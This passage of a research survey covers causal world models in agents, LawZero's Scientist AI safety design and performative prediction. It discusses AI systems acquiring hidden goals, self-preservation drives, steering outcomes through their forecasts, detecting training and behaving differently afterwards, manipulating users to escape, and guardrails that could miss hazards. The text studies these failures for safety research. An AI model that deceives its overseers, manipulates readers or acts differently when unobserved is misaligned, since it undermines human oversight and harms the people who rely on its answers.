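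### Watching and choosing in animals and people

Held and Hein's 1963 experiment, which inspired the later work on the tandem effect, used pairs of kittens. One kitten walked around a cylinder with striped walls, and a mechanical linkage moved the other, carried in a basket, along a matching path. The passive kittens later had trouble with tasks such as stretching out their paws towards an approaching surface. They had not learned the connection between their own movements and what they saw. This problem concerns control of one's own body, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an animal can learn other causes by watching.

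Young children can learn causes by watching others act. In a 2012 study by Andrew Meltzoff, Anna Waismeyer and Alison Gopnik, two-year-olds watched an adult use two objects, only one of which made a machine produce a reward. The children then tended to choose the object that had worked. They were much less likely to act on the same pattern of events when no person had caused it. Toddlers thus seem to treat other people's actions as a special source of causal evidence, as a passive learner should if those actions are not confounded.

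Learning from others' actions may still be less effective than choosing one's own. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* compares the two directly in an experiment with 306 adults. Each participant had to work out which of four objects were "nexioms", objects that can switch on a machine. Any one nexiom was enough under the disjunctive rule, while the conjunctive rule required all of the nexioms to be on the machine together.

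The 16 possible sets of nexioms and two possible rules give 32 hypotheses. The conjunctive rule is harder to discover. If object 1 switches the machine on alone, it must be a nexiom. But if objects 1 and 2 switch it on together, either might have done so alone, or both might be necessary, so more tests are needed.

A third of the participants were active explorers, who chose their own tests. Each passive observer watched the complete sequence of tests and results from one explorer. The passive proposers also suggested tests, but the results they saw came from an explorer's tests instead of their own. Under the conjunctive rule, the shares who answered correctly were:

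| Group | Identified exactly the right objects | Identified the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Active explorers | 69% | 82% |
| Passive observers | 45% | 69% |
| Passive proposers | 12% | 57% |

Explorers and observers had exactly the same evidence, so differences in evidence can't explain the gap between them. The researchers suggest that explorers benefited because they could test the hypotheses they had in mind. An observer with a different hypothesis may not have seen the point of a test, or may have forgotten its result by the time it became relevant. With only 51 people in each group, the size of the gap is uncertain. Under the disjunctive rule, all three groups generally did better, and the explorers again did best.

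Planning tests did not help people when they could not see the results. The proposers' 12% is not far above the 6% expected from random guessing. They may have done worse than the observers because they had to keep the tests they proposed separate from the ones that produced the results, and mixing the two up would have given them misleading evidence.

The researchers gave the same task to six language models, which chose their own tests. GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 conjunctive games and all 24 disjunctive ones. The human explorers did so in 34 of 51 conjunctive games and 48 of 51 disjunctive ones. The other models' results varied widely, and the weakest, DeepSeek's chat model, solved only one conjunctive game. The researchers didn't test any model as a passive observer, so the study can't show whether the models would also have done worse when watching someone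 else's tests.

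## Whether good decisions require a causal model

Researchers can infer what a system must know from how well it decides, as well as by asking it causal questions. A system may need little causal knowledge if conditions don't change. In the first clinic, a forecaster who knows only the raw recovery rates of treated and untreated patients will be right as long as the doctors keep choosing whom to treat by severity. If a coin toss decided instead, both rates would change, and the forecaster could not work out the new ones just from being told about the switch.

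Richens and Everitt proved a general result of this kind. A system that decides well across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. They measure the quality of decisions by regret, which is the gap between the best achievable average payoff and the system's own:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | system's policy]

Here U is the payoff. A forecaster that is right 80% of the time when the best possible rate is 85% has a regret of five percentage points.

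The theorem covers interventions that fix, flip or shift a variable regardless of the other variables' values, and random mixtures of these interventions. The system is told which change has occurred but is not trained under the new conditions. Unannounced changes would be harder to handle, so they require at least as much knowledge.

### How choices reveal the model

Suppose a system forecasts whether gene Y is active in a cell and earns a point for each correct forecast. Y is active in 60% of cells if a laboratory switches gene X on, and in 30% if it switches X off. An observer sees only the system's forecasts of "active" or "inactive", not these percentages.

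With X on, the best forecast is "active", from which the observer can infer only that Y's chance of being active is at least 50%. To find the exact figure, the laboratory switches X on in a share q of the cells and switches Y itself off in the rest. The system is given q but not which intervention each cell received. Y is then active in a share 0.6q of the cells, so the best forecast changes from "inactive" to "active" as q rises past 0.833, where 0.6q = 0.5. An observer who varies q and sees the forecast change there can calculate the chance as 0.5/0.833 = 0.6.

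The laboratory then mixes the cells that have X off with cells in which it has switched Y on. The share with Y active is 0.3q + (1 − q), which equals 50% at q = 0.714, so the observer can recover the 30% from q. The two percentages differ, so X influences Y. They would be equal if Y drove X instead, even if the two genes were closely correlated in undisturbed cells.

The general proof works backwards from the variables that determine the payoff to their causes, then to the causes of those, holding all other variables fixed at each step. If the system has no regret, its choices are enough to identify the graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff, including variables the system cannot observe. The only exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects how widely the payoff varies but not its average.

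A system with some regret may change its forecast slightly too early or too late. If its accuracy can be five points below the best possible, it may change its forecast for cells with X on anywhere between q = 0.79 and q = 0.875, and the observer's estimate will be between 57% and 63%. With a regret of ten points, the estimate will be between 55% and 67%. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. The observer might miss a weak influence altogether, such as an effect of two points.

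They also simulated 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. Even when the allowed regret was 30% of the difference in payoff between the two available decisions, the method correctly identified which variable was the cause about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A theorem about prediction

The theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the variables that determine their payoff. Forecasting Y does not alter Y, so the theorem applies to the gene example and to standard classification tasks. It does not cover driving a car, because steering changes the situation that determines the payoff. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper titled "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under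 mediation".

This theorem therefore requires causal knowledge for robustness, not for acting. A predictor that stays accurate through all these changes must have causal knowledge even if it never acts.

The theorem also assumes the payoff rule is known, including how the decision affects the payoff. It concerns the causal relations among the other variables, not how a system learns what its own actions do. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor prescribes pain relief to patients who may have either of two diseases that nobody can observe directly. The known payoff rule includes how the drug's effectiveness depends on which diseases a patient has. Someone who could cure each disease separately could work out whether one causes the other by watching how the doctor's prescriptions changed after each cure. A passive learner could do the same from a record of the cures and prescriptions, if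 the doctor adapted well.

The result does not establish how a robust system gets its causal knowledge, which could come from its own trials, other people's experiments or assumptions that engineers built in. If the training data and assumptions do not determine the causal model, no training method can guarantee low regret across all the changes. Rewarding robustness encourages a system to learn the model, but it does not supply the missing evidence.

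Robustness to every mixture of changes to every relevant variable is a demanding condition. Richens and Everitt expect systems that can handle fewer changes to have less complete causal knowledge. "Having learned" a model here means only that someone could reconstruct it from the system's choices, which does not show that the system stores or consults a causal graph.

### Agents that can reach many goals

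A system may instead face new goals in an unchanged world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have an internal model of the world if it succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks. For such agents, the proof contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour does not need an internal model because the world is its own best model.

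The agent can see the current state of a world with finitely many states. The chances of moving between states never change, and every state is reachable from every other. A simple goal is to reach a state or take an action there, either immediately, at the next step or eventually. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals it combines in sequence. A goal can also include alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal, up to depth n, is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

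Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time, and the door then closes again. To extract this figure, an observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can raise its left arm first, and then the door must open at most k times in ten pushes, or it can raise its right arm first, and then the door must open more than k times. The arm it raises shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

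The chance of at most six openings is 35%, so with k = 6 an ideal robot bets on more than six. The chance of at most seven is 62%, so with k = 7 it bets on at most seven. The algorithm subtracts a half from the k at which the bet changes, here 7, and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 65%. With 100 pushes, the bet changes at k = 70 and the estimate is 69.5%. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives all the transition probabilities, which are the chances of each next state after each action.

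If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the error satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal of 10 pushes has depth 21, and one of 100 pushes has depth 201. At a 10% failure rate, the bound for the door is about 15 percentage points at depth 21 and 5 at depth 201. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible chance of success must know the door's probability to within 5 points if it maintains that performance up to a depth of about 1,700. Rare events are an exception. For an event with a 0.1% chance, the bound at depth 201 and a 10% failure rate is 0.33 points, so the agent may perform this well without knowing that the event can happen.

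A short-sighted agent, which pursues only goals for the very next step, need not have a causal model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If a door is equally likely to open whatever a robot does, every choice is optimal, whether that likelihood is 1% or 99%. Richens and colleagues use such a world to prove that even a perfect short-sighted agent's choices can't be used to narrow down the transition probabilities.

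They tested a simpler version of their algorithm in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned passively from records of random actions. At a goal depth of 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 recorded steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. However, the agents planned with an explicit world model, so the test shows that the extraction works but doesn't show that agents built without such a model acquire one.

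The extracted model may also leave some causal questions open. Suppose pressing a button turns on a light and a buzzer within the same time step. The transition probabilities predict both, but they may not show whether the light triggers the buzzer or the other way around. An agent that can only press the button does not need to know. But if someone removed the bulb, the agent would need to know whether the buzzer would still sound. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in the world requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same world.

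### Random choices and hidden states

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions that the agent never chooses at random and sees the whole state. In one of them, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proved that agents that randomise must also have learned the transition probabilities if their failure rate is below one half. An agent could reach a failure rate of one half by tossing a coin for every bet, and its choices would then reveal nothing.

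Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomise. The observer can ask the robot to choose between the door opening several times in a row and the door staying shut once. An ideal robot prefers three openings in a row (a 34% chance) to one failure to open (30%), but prefers one failure to four openings in a row (24%). These two choices show that the door's probability of opening is between 68% and 72%. With such goals, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the earlier bound.

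The result for hidden states is weaker than it may seem. It holds even for an agent that can't tell any two states apart. Because the goals have no deadline, the agent can place its bet and then act at random until it has happened to push the door often enough. It must still know the door's probability to bet well, because the goals refer to the true states. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always observed the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

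Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, therefore asks what an agent must be able to predict about its future observations. The agent bets on whether a given sequence of actions will lead to a given observation. The bet doesn't affect the world, so a system that only predicts could take the same test. The results require only low average regret, so they hold even if the agent does badly on some bets.

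Simple yes-or-no bets show only whether the agent treats an outcome as more or less likely than not. Nayebi constructs two worlds with different probabilities but the same best bets. The solution is to let the agent choose between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The point where it switches to the lottery reveals the probability. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ, measured here as a share of the best possible chance of winning, the average squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries, the typical error is therefore at most five percentage points if there is no regret, and at most 15 if the average regret is 1%.

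Nayebi also proves that an agent with low regret must remember the differences between past events that call for opposite confident bets, even if its latest observation is the same in both cases. In the fully observed case, the recovered probabilities describe interventions only if the agent's choice of an action a amounts to do(a). This condition would fail in the greedy casino, where drink and blinking lights influence both the gambler's choice and the payout. Even when the condition holds, the probabilities are generally not enough to answer counterfactual questions.

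### From a causal model to a policy

The converse is simpler, because a planner with an accurate causal model can calculate the average payoff of each available decision and choose the best. Richens and Everitt show that this works for any payoff that depends on the decision and the modelled variables, and after any known soft intervention. If the model is slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the model's error.

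According to the model of the first clinic, treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in severe cases and 10 in mild ones. A planner maximising recoveries would treat everyone. A planner that also weighed the cost of treatment would treat only the severe cases if each treatment cost as much as 0.15 recoveries were worth. A planner minimising recoveries would treat no one. The model doesn't specify which goal to pursue, so all three planners can use it without further data.

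Besides the model, a planner needs a goal stated in terms of variables the model contains, so a model without a variable for pain cannot be used to plan for less of it. Searching for a plan also takes computation. With five possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion sequences of actions. If the world has only 20 states, the planner can instead work backwards from the last step, evaluating 2,000 combinations of state, action and step. This method is impractical when there are as many possible states as possible camera images.

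The planner must also know at least roughly what situation it is in. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* considers a planner that is uncertain about both the current state and how its environment has changed. The planner assigns a probability to each combination of state and change, and updates these probabilities as it observes more. The paper proves that, for plans of limited length, tracking both in this way preserves the mathematical structure that a standard planning method relies on.

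Finally, the chosen action has no effect until something carries it out, such as a motor, a computer program or a person who follows the advice. The results can then improve the model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that an agent's own experience makes its world model more accurate in the situations that matter most to its decisions.

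## Training a predictor that has no stake in outcomes

A causal world model can serve a planner with any goal, including a harmful one. Some researchers therefore want to build AI systems that learn such a model without acquiring goals. The most developed proposal is the Scientist AI, designed by LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. Bengio and several co-authors proposed it that year as an alternative to AI agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a formal case that it would be safe. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million for the work.

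The proposal addresses two features of current training. Language models learn from text written by people with goals, so they may come to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward the answers evaluators prefer, which selects answers for their effect on people. Bengio and colleagues call the possible result implicit agency, goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not be visible in the system's answers.

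Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. LawZero wants a system with high intelligence, few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

### Recording who said what

Most text records what somebody chose to write. The first step of the design, contextualisation, rewrites a sentence X as "source S asserted X" and adds details such as the date. Whether X is true becomes a hidden variable that the predictor has to infer. A sentence stays in the data as plain fact only if it reports a direct measurement, the output of a computation or something proven.

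One of the paper's examples is a 2025 web page on which the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. The claim is false, but it is true that the society made it. Recording who said something also turns text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", into a claim about the world, such as "Yoshua said 'Hello!'".

Suppose a manufacturer's claim that a pesticide is harmless to fish appears on 1,000 websites, and one independent laboratory reports that it kills them. A system that had learned to continue text would usually complete the sentence "This pesticide is" with "harmless". The Scientist AI should instead ask how likely each statement would be if the pesticide were harmless and if it were not. A manufacturer that wants to sell the product might call it harmless 99% of the time if it is and 90% of the time if it isn't,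 so the claim is weak evidence. The laboratory might report dead fish 10% of the time if the pesticide is harmless and 90% of the time if it is harmful. Starting from even odds, the calculation is

harmless : harmful = 0.99 × 0.10 : 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.099 : 0.81

so there is an 11% chance that the pesticide is harmless. The other 999 copies change nothing if websites would have copied the claim whether or not it was true.

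The Scientist AI would treat the manufacturer's wish to sell as part of the explanation for the manufacturer's text. A system that imitated the text would learn to write like the manufacturer, whereas the Scientist AI would learn that sellers praise their products, and would discount the praise. Similarly, it would treat a story about someone fighting to stay alive as evidence about how people write and behave, rather than as a pattern to continue.

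However, the records don't include error rates for manufacturers and laboratories. Like a learner using the nurse's notes in the first clinic, the predictor has to estimate these rates from cases where someone later measured the truth or from sources with independent errors. If all sources shared the same bias, their statements could be the same whether the claims were true or false.

Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the best explanations will usually include facts about the world as well as facts about what people say. They argue that the state of the world usually causes people's beliefs, and that one fact can explain statements by many people in many settings, each of which would otherwise need its own explanation. They present this as an assumption for researchers to test. They specify what contextualisation must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for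 it. If an algorithm marked a false claim as a measurement, the predictor would be trained to treat that claim as fact.

### Weighing causal explanations

The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, which is what a perfect reasoner would believe after combining its initial beliefs with the data:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

The formula gives the probability of a statement y in a context x, where P₀ is the prior (the beliefs before any data) and Dₙ is the set of n contextualised records. The prior covers causal models written as computer programs and favours short ones. Models that made the records likely gain weight, and the posterior averages all the models' predictions, weighted accordingly.

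No computer could carry out this calculation exactly, so LawZero plans to train a neural network, called Q, to approximate it. LawZero cannot start from an existing language model, because all of Q's training data must be contextualised. Bengio and colleagues argue that Q could be as capable as a language model of the same size, since contextualisation adds information to the text and removes none, but they have not tested this.

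Here, an honest answer is one that depends on the prior, the data and the class of models, and not on the answer's effects. An honest answer can be wrong. For example, if the laboratory had falsified its report, 11% would still be the honest answer under the assumptions above.

A second trained component, the explainer, proposes hidden statements that may bear on a question. When a record contains the claim X, "X is true" must be among them. This gives the predictor practice in judging facts in subjects where the data contain few measurements. Suppose someone asks whether fish will die in a river below sprayed fields. The explainer might propose "the pesticide is harmful to fish", which the predictor considers 89% likely. If the predictor expects deaths with a probability of 60% if the pesticide is harmful and 5% if it isn't, the answer is

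0.89 × 0.60 + 0.11 × 0.05 ≈ 0.54

and the user can inspect the steps that led to it. The explainer does not have to be neutral, as Fornasiere and colleagues point out, because the predictor judges everything it proposes. But if the explainer never mentioned an important hazard, the answer would rest on the predictor's quick estimate without the benefit of that reasoning.

### Keeping consequences out of training

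Consequence-invariant training never rewards or selects a predictor for what its released predictions bring about. Developers would break this rule if they released two versions that fit the records equally well for a month and then kept the one whose users made more money, even though that effect is welcome. Keeping the version whose forecasts came true more often after release would also break it, because releasing a forecast can help make it come true. The developers could add that month's events to the records for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

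Training can still include questions about consequences. It may penalize the predictor for misjudging how likely a bank run would be if the predictor released a gloomy forecast, but not for causing one.

Consequence-invariant training is formally defined by a symmetry. For any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike, since they differ only in which of several equally likely futures they favour.

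In the paper's example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the predictor's forecast influences the direction. Any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling, so accuracy does not determine which one to give. A predictor with the goal of bringing the marker to +5 could forecast a 70% chance of a move to the right whenever the marker was below +5, and a 30% chance whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this because left and right are mirror images here. If it pushes the marker right at +3, it must push equally hard to the left at −3, which is away from +5.

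The same predictor could still steer the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection that invariance gives in the real world depends on how many such symmetries there are, which Bengio and colleagues leave open.

The paper proves that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. A partly trained network usually won't be, since its errors may happen to favour one outcome, so the paper applies the requirement to the training process instead. Whether training meets this requirement is difficult to check by observing the system's behaviour. Even training that meets it might produce a harmful predictor by chance, and the paper's main theorem is meant to bound how often that happens.

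### The safety bound

The theorem concerns a harmful event, H, that the designers choose, such as the system escaping human oversight. A scaffold, which is ordinary program code, calls the predictor and controls what happens to its answers. The scaffold includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if the predictor itself estimates that releasing it would increase the probability of H too much.

A predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit despite the guardrail. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a limit of 0.1 would allow a 1% risk to rise to about 1.1%. The exact posterior, not the true state of the world, determines how much the risk rises.

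Training tries to reduce the loss, which here measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior's. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands, each containing predictors with nearly the same loss, and prove that at every step of training

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any loss band, among networks with random starting weights, before any training. C_bad is a limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a band.

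For example, if at most one in a million untrained networks in any band were dangerous (R_shell) and training could multiply that share by no more than 100 (C_bad), the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. This is because the dangerous share of every band after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't be higher. But if training could turn a one-in-a-million type of predictor into the usual result, C_bad would be a million and the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing. The bound is therefore reassuring only if there are reasons to think that both terms are small.

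### Are dangerous predictors rare?

R_shell is arguably small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose the Scientist AI checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. Causing H might require the predictor to misjudge 100 critical replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

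The theorem does not assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues offer the figure only as an illustration. The figure could be far too low, because one network with one set of weights gives all 10,000 answers. If one in 1,000 networks in some band underrated any harm that builds up gradually, and this flaw produced all the errors, R_shell would be at least 0.001.

An appendix to the paper gives a geometric version of the argument. Suppose a predictor answers a million questions, and H requires at least 0.1% of its total squared error to fall on 100 safety-critical answers, which is ten times their even share. If errors were spread in random directions, the appendix's formula implies that fewer than one predictor in 10³⁰⁰ would meet this condition. But if typical predictors already had 0.1% of their error on those answers, the formula would give no protection. According to the appendix,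 such predictors can also be far more common if the harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalises.

C_bad should be small, according to the paper, because consequence-invariant training does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It could favour them only through an accidental link between danger and something that does affect training, such as accuracy or coherence. But that link could be strong. If the same internal process made a network both more accurate and more dangerous, training for accuracy would also select for danger.

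Neither term has a measured value. Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice, and the work listed on LawZero's *Research* page in late November 2026 included no estimate of either. R_shell is especially difficult to estimate because networks with random weights almost never predict well, so generating more of them would provide little information about the low-loss bands.

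The paper proposes a way to test the claim. Researchers would train many networks from different starting points, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that the assumed values were too low, but finding none would not confirm them. Researchers could also check whether quantities visible during training, such as the size of a network's updates, predict which networks are dangerous. If they did, researchers might be able to concentrate training on those networks.

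For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, the paper offers a simpler result. With unlimited computing power, the predictor would match the posterior, so it would be safe if releasing the posterior's own answers through the guardrail were safe. This result avoids both terms, but it doesn't cover partly trained predictors, and any real predictor would be only partly trained.

### Limits the authors state

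In announcing its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero describes the chance of producing a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions, but notes that the argument rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. The paper gives no figure for this chance in any real system.

The theorem covers only harmful goals that arise within the predictor. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, or agents that people build on the predictor. It also does not cover interactions between several predictors, or cases where someone chooses the prior or the data so that the posterior itself leads to harm. Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that the posterior's answers are safe when taken together, since the small risks from many released answers could add up.

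They do not say how to define harm. They write that a definition able to withstand strong pressure to exploit its gaps would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their design can work with a less robust definition, because the definition guides only the guardrail and the analysis and is never a goal in the predictor's training.

### Goals that training does not reward

Even a network trained only for accuracy might develop a process that pursues a goal. For example, predicting a strong chess player's moves may require searching for good moves. Training would then strengthen the search because it improved the predictions, even though nothing rewarded winning. Such a process might later influence the network's answers to other questions.

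Bengio and colleagues reply that dangerous answers, whether they came from an inner goal or from ordinary error, would require the predictor to depart from the posterior on many safety questions in a coordinated way. Such departures raise the loss, because the design requires a minimum share of the training questions to be about harm. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to sustain a plan across many answers.

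The penalty could be tiny, though. If 1% of training questions were about harm and a network gave dangerous answers to one in 1,000 of those, only one training question in 100,000 would expose the problem. The reply therefore depends mostly on such networks being rare, which is the unmeasured part of the bound. There is still a real difference from reinforcement learning on outcomes, which would directly reinforce a harmful strategy that earned more reward. Here, such a strategy would have to arise as a side effect.

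An experiment by LawZero researchers on existing language models suggests another way a problem could go unnoticed during training. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read a particular sentence, then asked the models which sentence was affected. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances was dropout, which temporarily switches off parts of a network and which developers have used during training. The researchers therefore raise the possibility that a model could detect when it is being trained. A predictor with this ability might answer accurately during training and differently afterwards, and developers could not see the difference in its training loss.

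### Beliefs that never reach words

A network may also contain information that does not appear in its answers. Getting it to report this information is called eliciting latent knowledge. In the Scientist AI, the hidden variable "X is true" might come to mean "well-informed people would say X". The two agree in most records, so a predictor could use the wrong one and still have a low loss.

Bengio and colleagues expect the data to favour the literal meaning of "X is true", because that meaning has to fit measurements, paraphrases, translations and contradictory claims together. For instance, if experts called a pesticide harmless and later measurements showed that it wasn't, only the literal meaning would fit the measurements. The explainer is a further safeguard, because its statements contribute to the final probability. A plausible explanation that didn't support the answer would therefore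 break the rules of probability and raise the loss.

The paper concedes that this solves only part of the problem, since some of what a network represents may be impossible to put into words. It again relies on the safety bound, because hidden beliefs would cause the harm in question only if they led to coordinated errors. It also suggests tests, such as asking about a claim both as a fact and as something people say, or rephrasing and translating a question to see whether the answer changes.

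These tests and the training data are most informative when someone can measure the truth. But a guardrail may have to judge whether another AI system intends to cause harm, and the paper counts intentions among the things nobody can observe directly. For such questions, there may be no measurements that distinguish what is true from what informed people would say.

### Is the predictor really not an agent?

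Fornasiere and colleagues describe a chess engine as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and an ordinary classifier as not goal-directed. But a classifier that rated chess moves by quality would become a chess player, with no change to the classifier itself, if someone attached a program that played its highest-rated move. This suggests that the line between agents and non-agents is less sharp than the contrast implies.

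LawZero's researchers accept much of this. Fornasiere and colleagues treat all three parts of agency as matters of degree, and Bengio and colleagues say that a system built around the predictor may be an agent even if the predictor isn't. Their safety case depends only on whether training selected the predictor's answers for their effects. A company that trained a chatbot to sell a drug would reward whatever claims persuaded customers to buy it. An honest predictor would give the same estimate of the drug's effect to a doctor who planned to prescribe it and to an official who planned to ban it.

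This distinction remains useful even if no clear line separates agents from everything else. A correct answer to "which plan would work?" could still help someone carry out a harmful plan.

### Dangers the data do not reveal

The theorem defines danger in terms of the posterior, so it can miss a hazard to which the posterior assigns too little probability. If the records contained no evidence that a new chemical process was explosive, a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly might let instructions for the process pass the guardrail, yet that predictor would not be dangerous by the theorem's definition.

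Suppose nobody has mixed two new gases. Theory A predicts that the mixture is harmless, and theory B predicts a 20% chance of an explosion. The existing data fit both theories equally well. A scientist might run a small test, but Fornasiere and colleagues explain that the Scientist AI has no drive to resolve such uncertainty and would average the theories' predictions, weighted by their probabilities. If the theories were equally likely, it would estimate a 10% chance of an explosion, and a guardrail with a low risk threshold would block the experiment. If its prior gave theory B a probability of 1 in 1,000, the estimate would be 0.02%, which might be low enough for the guardrail to allow the experiment.

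More computing power would not correct that weight, because it would only bring the predictor closer to the posterior, which changes only with new data. More data of the same kind might not help either. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem implies that, unless the records included relevant experiments, the predictor's answers about interventions would generally still depend on its prior over causal models.

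The paper replies that an honest predictor would represent its uncertainty, which should make the guardrail more cautious, and that later training runs could include new observations. This works for a hazard to which the predictor assigns a reasonable probability, but not for one to which it assigns almost none.

The formal argument also assumes that the data will eventually reveal everything observations could reveal about the true causal model, and that every future event follows a mechanism that was already at work in the past. The second assumption is plausible for the laws of physics, but a new technology may combine known mechanisms in ways that no record describes, and the predictor would have to work out the result. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the posterior would recognise the relevant hazards.

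### What LawZero had built by late 2026

In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the project was under way and that they planned to test each component at increasing scale. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components.

The organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). The Scientist AI would first be used as a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high.

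The research that LawZero listed in late November included no test of the Scientist AI. The experiment with disturbed activity used existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, which LawZero had not trained in the way it proposes. Bengio and colleagues suggest further training an existing language model on contextualised data as a cheaper early experiment. This would depart from the full design, but it could show whether the approach makes a model more accurate or safer than ordinary training does.

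## What happens when people and programs act on the predictions

A predictor's forecasts affect the world once people read them, even if its training ignores those effects. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it describes. In one of their examples, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

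According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it wrong. But in 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be right.

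### Two forecasts that both come true

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of the chance of a bank run, in which many customers withdraw their money at once. If the forecast is below 50%, readers stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it is 50% or more, readers hurry to the bank and the chance is 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are both self-fulfilling, and every other forecast is wrong. This simplifies an example from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), in which readers respond more gradually and a forecast of 60% is also self-fulfilling.

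Both forecasts have an expected squared error of 0.09, so accuracy gives no reason to publish one over the other. If panic made a run 99% likely instead, a forecast of 99% would have an expected squared error of about 0.01. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy measured after publication would then do best by causing the run.

Such rewards can also favour false forecasts. Suppose 8% of a lender's customers would default at its standard interest rate, and for each percentage point of forecast risk, the lender raises interest enough to add 0.2 percentage points to the default rate. A forecast of 10% is then correct, since 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 10, and its expected squared error is 0.09. If the forecast were 0%, it would be false, since 8% of customers would still default, but the expected squared error would be only 0.08 because fewer customers would default.

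Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches what the forecaster expects to happen after releasing it. For questions with two possible answers, some scoring rules can make the mismatch as small as desired if the forecast's influence is limited. No scoring rule can do this in general for questions with more than two answers. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits, such as subpoenaing documents from an institution that may have misreported a figure.

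Consequence-invariant training doesn't reward a predictor for what happens after its prediction is released, so it gives the predictor no incentive to cause a run. Something else must still determine whether the predictor says 10% or 90%.

### Forecasting a world without readers

One solution is to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed a system for this, called a counterfactual oracle, in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. As a worst case, they assume it seeks reward and would manipulate its users to escape if it could.

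Occasionally, at random, the design hides the oracle's answer from everyone. When it does, an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down without a reward before anyone reads the answer. Since the oracle can earn a reward only when its answer goes unread, it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if no one reads the answer.

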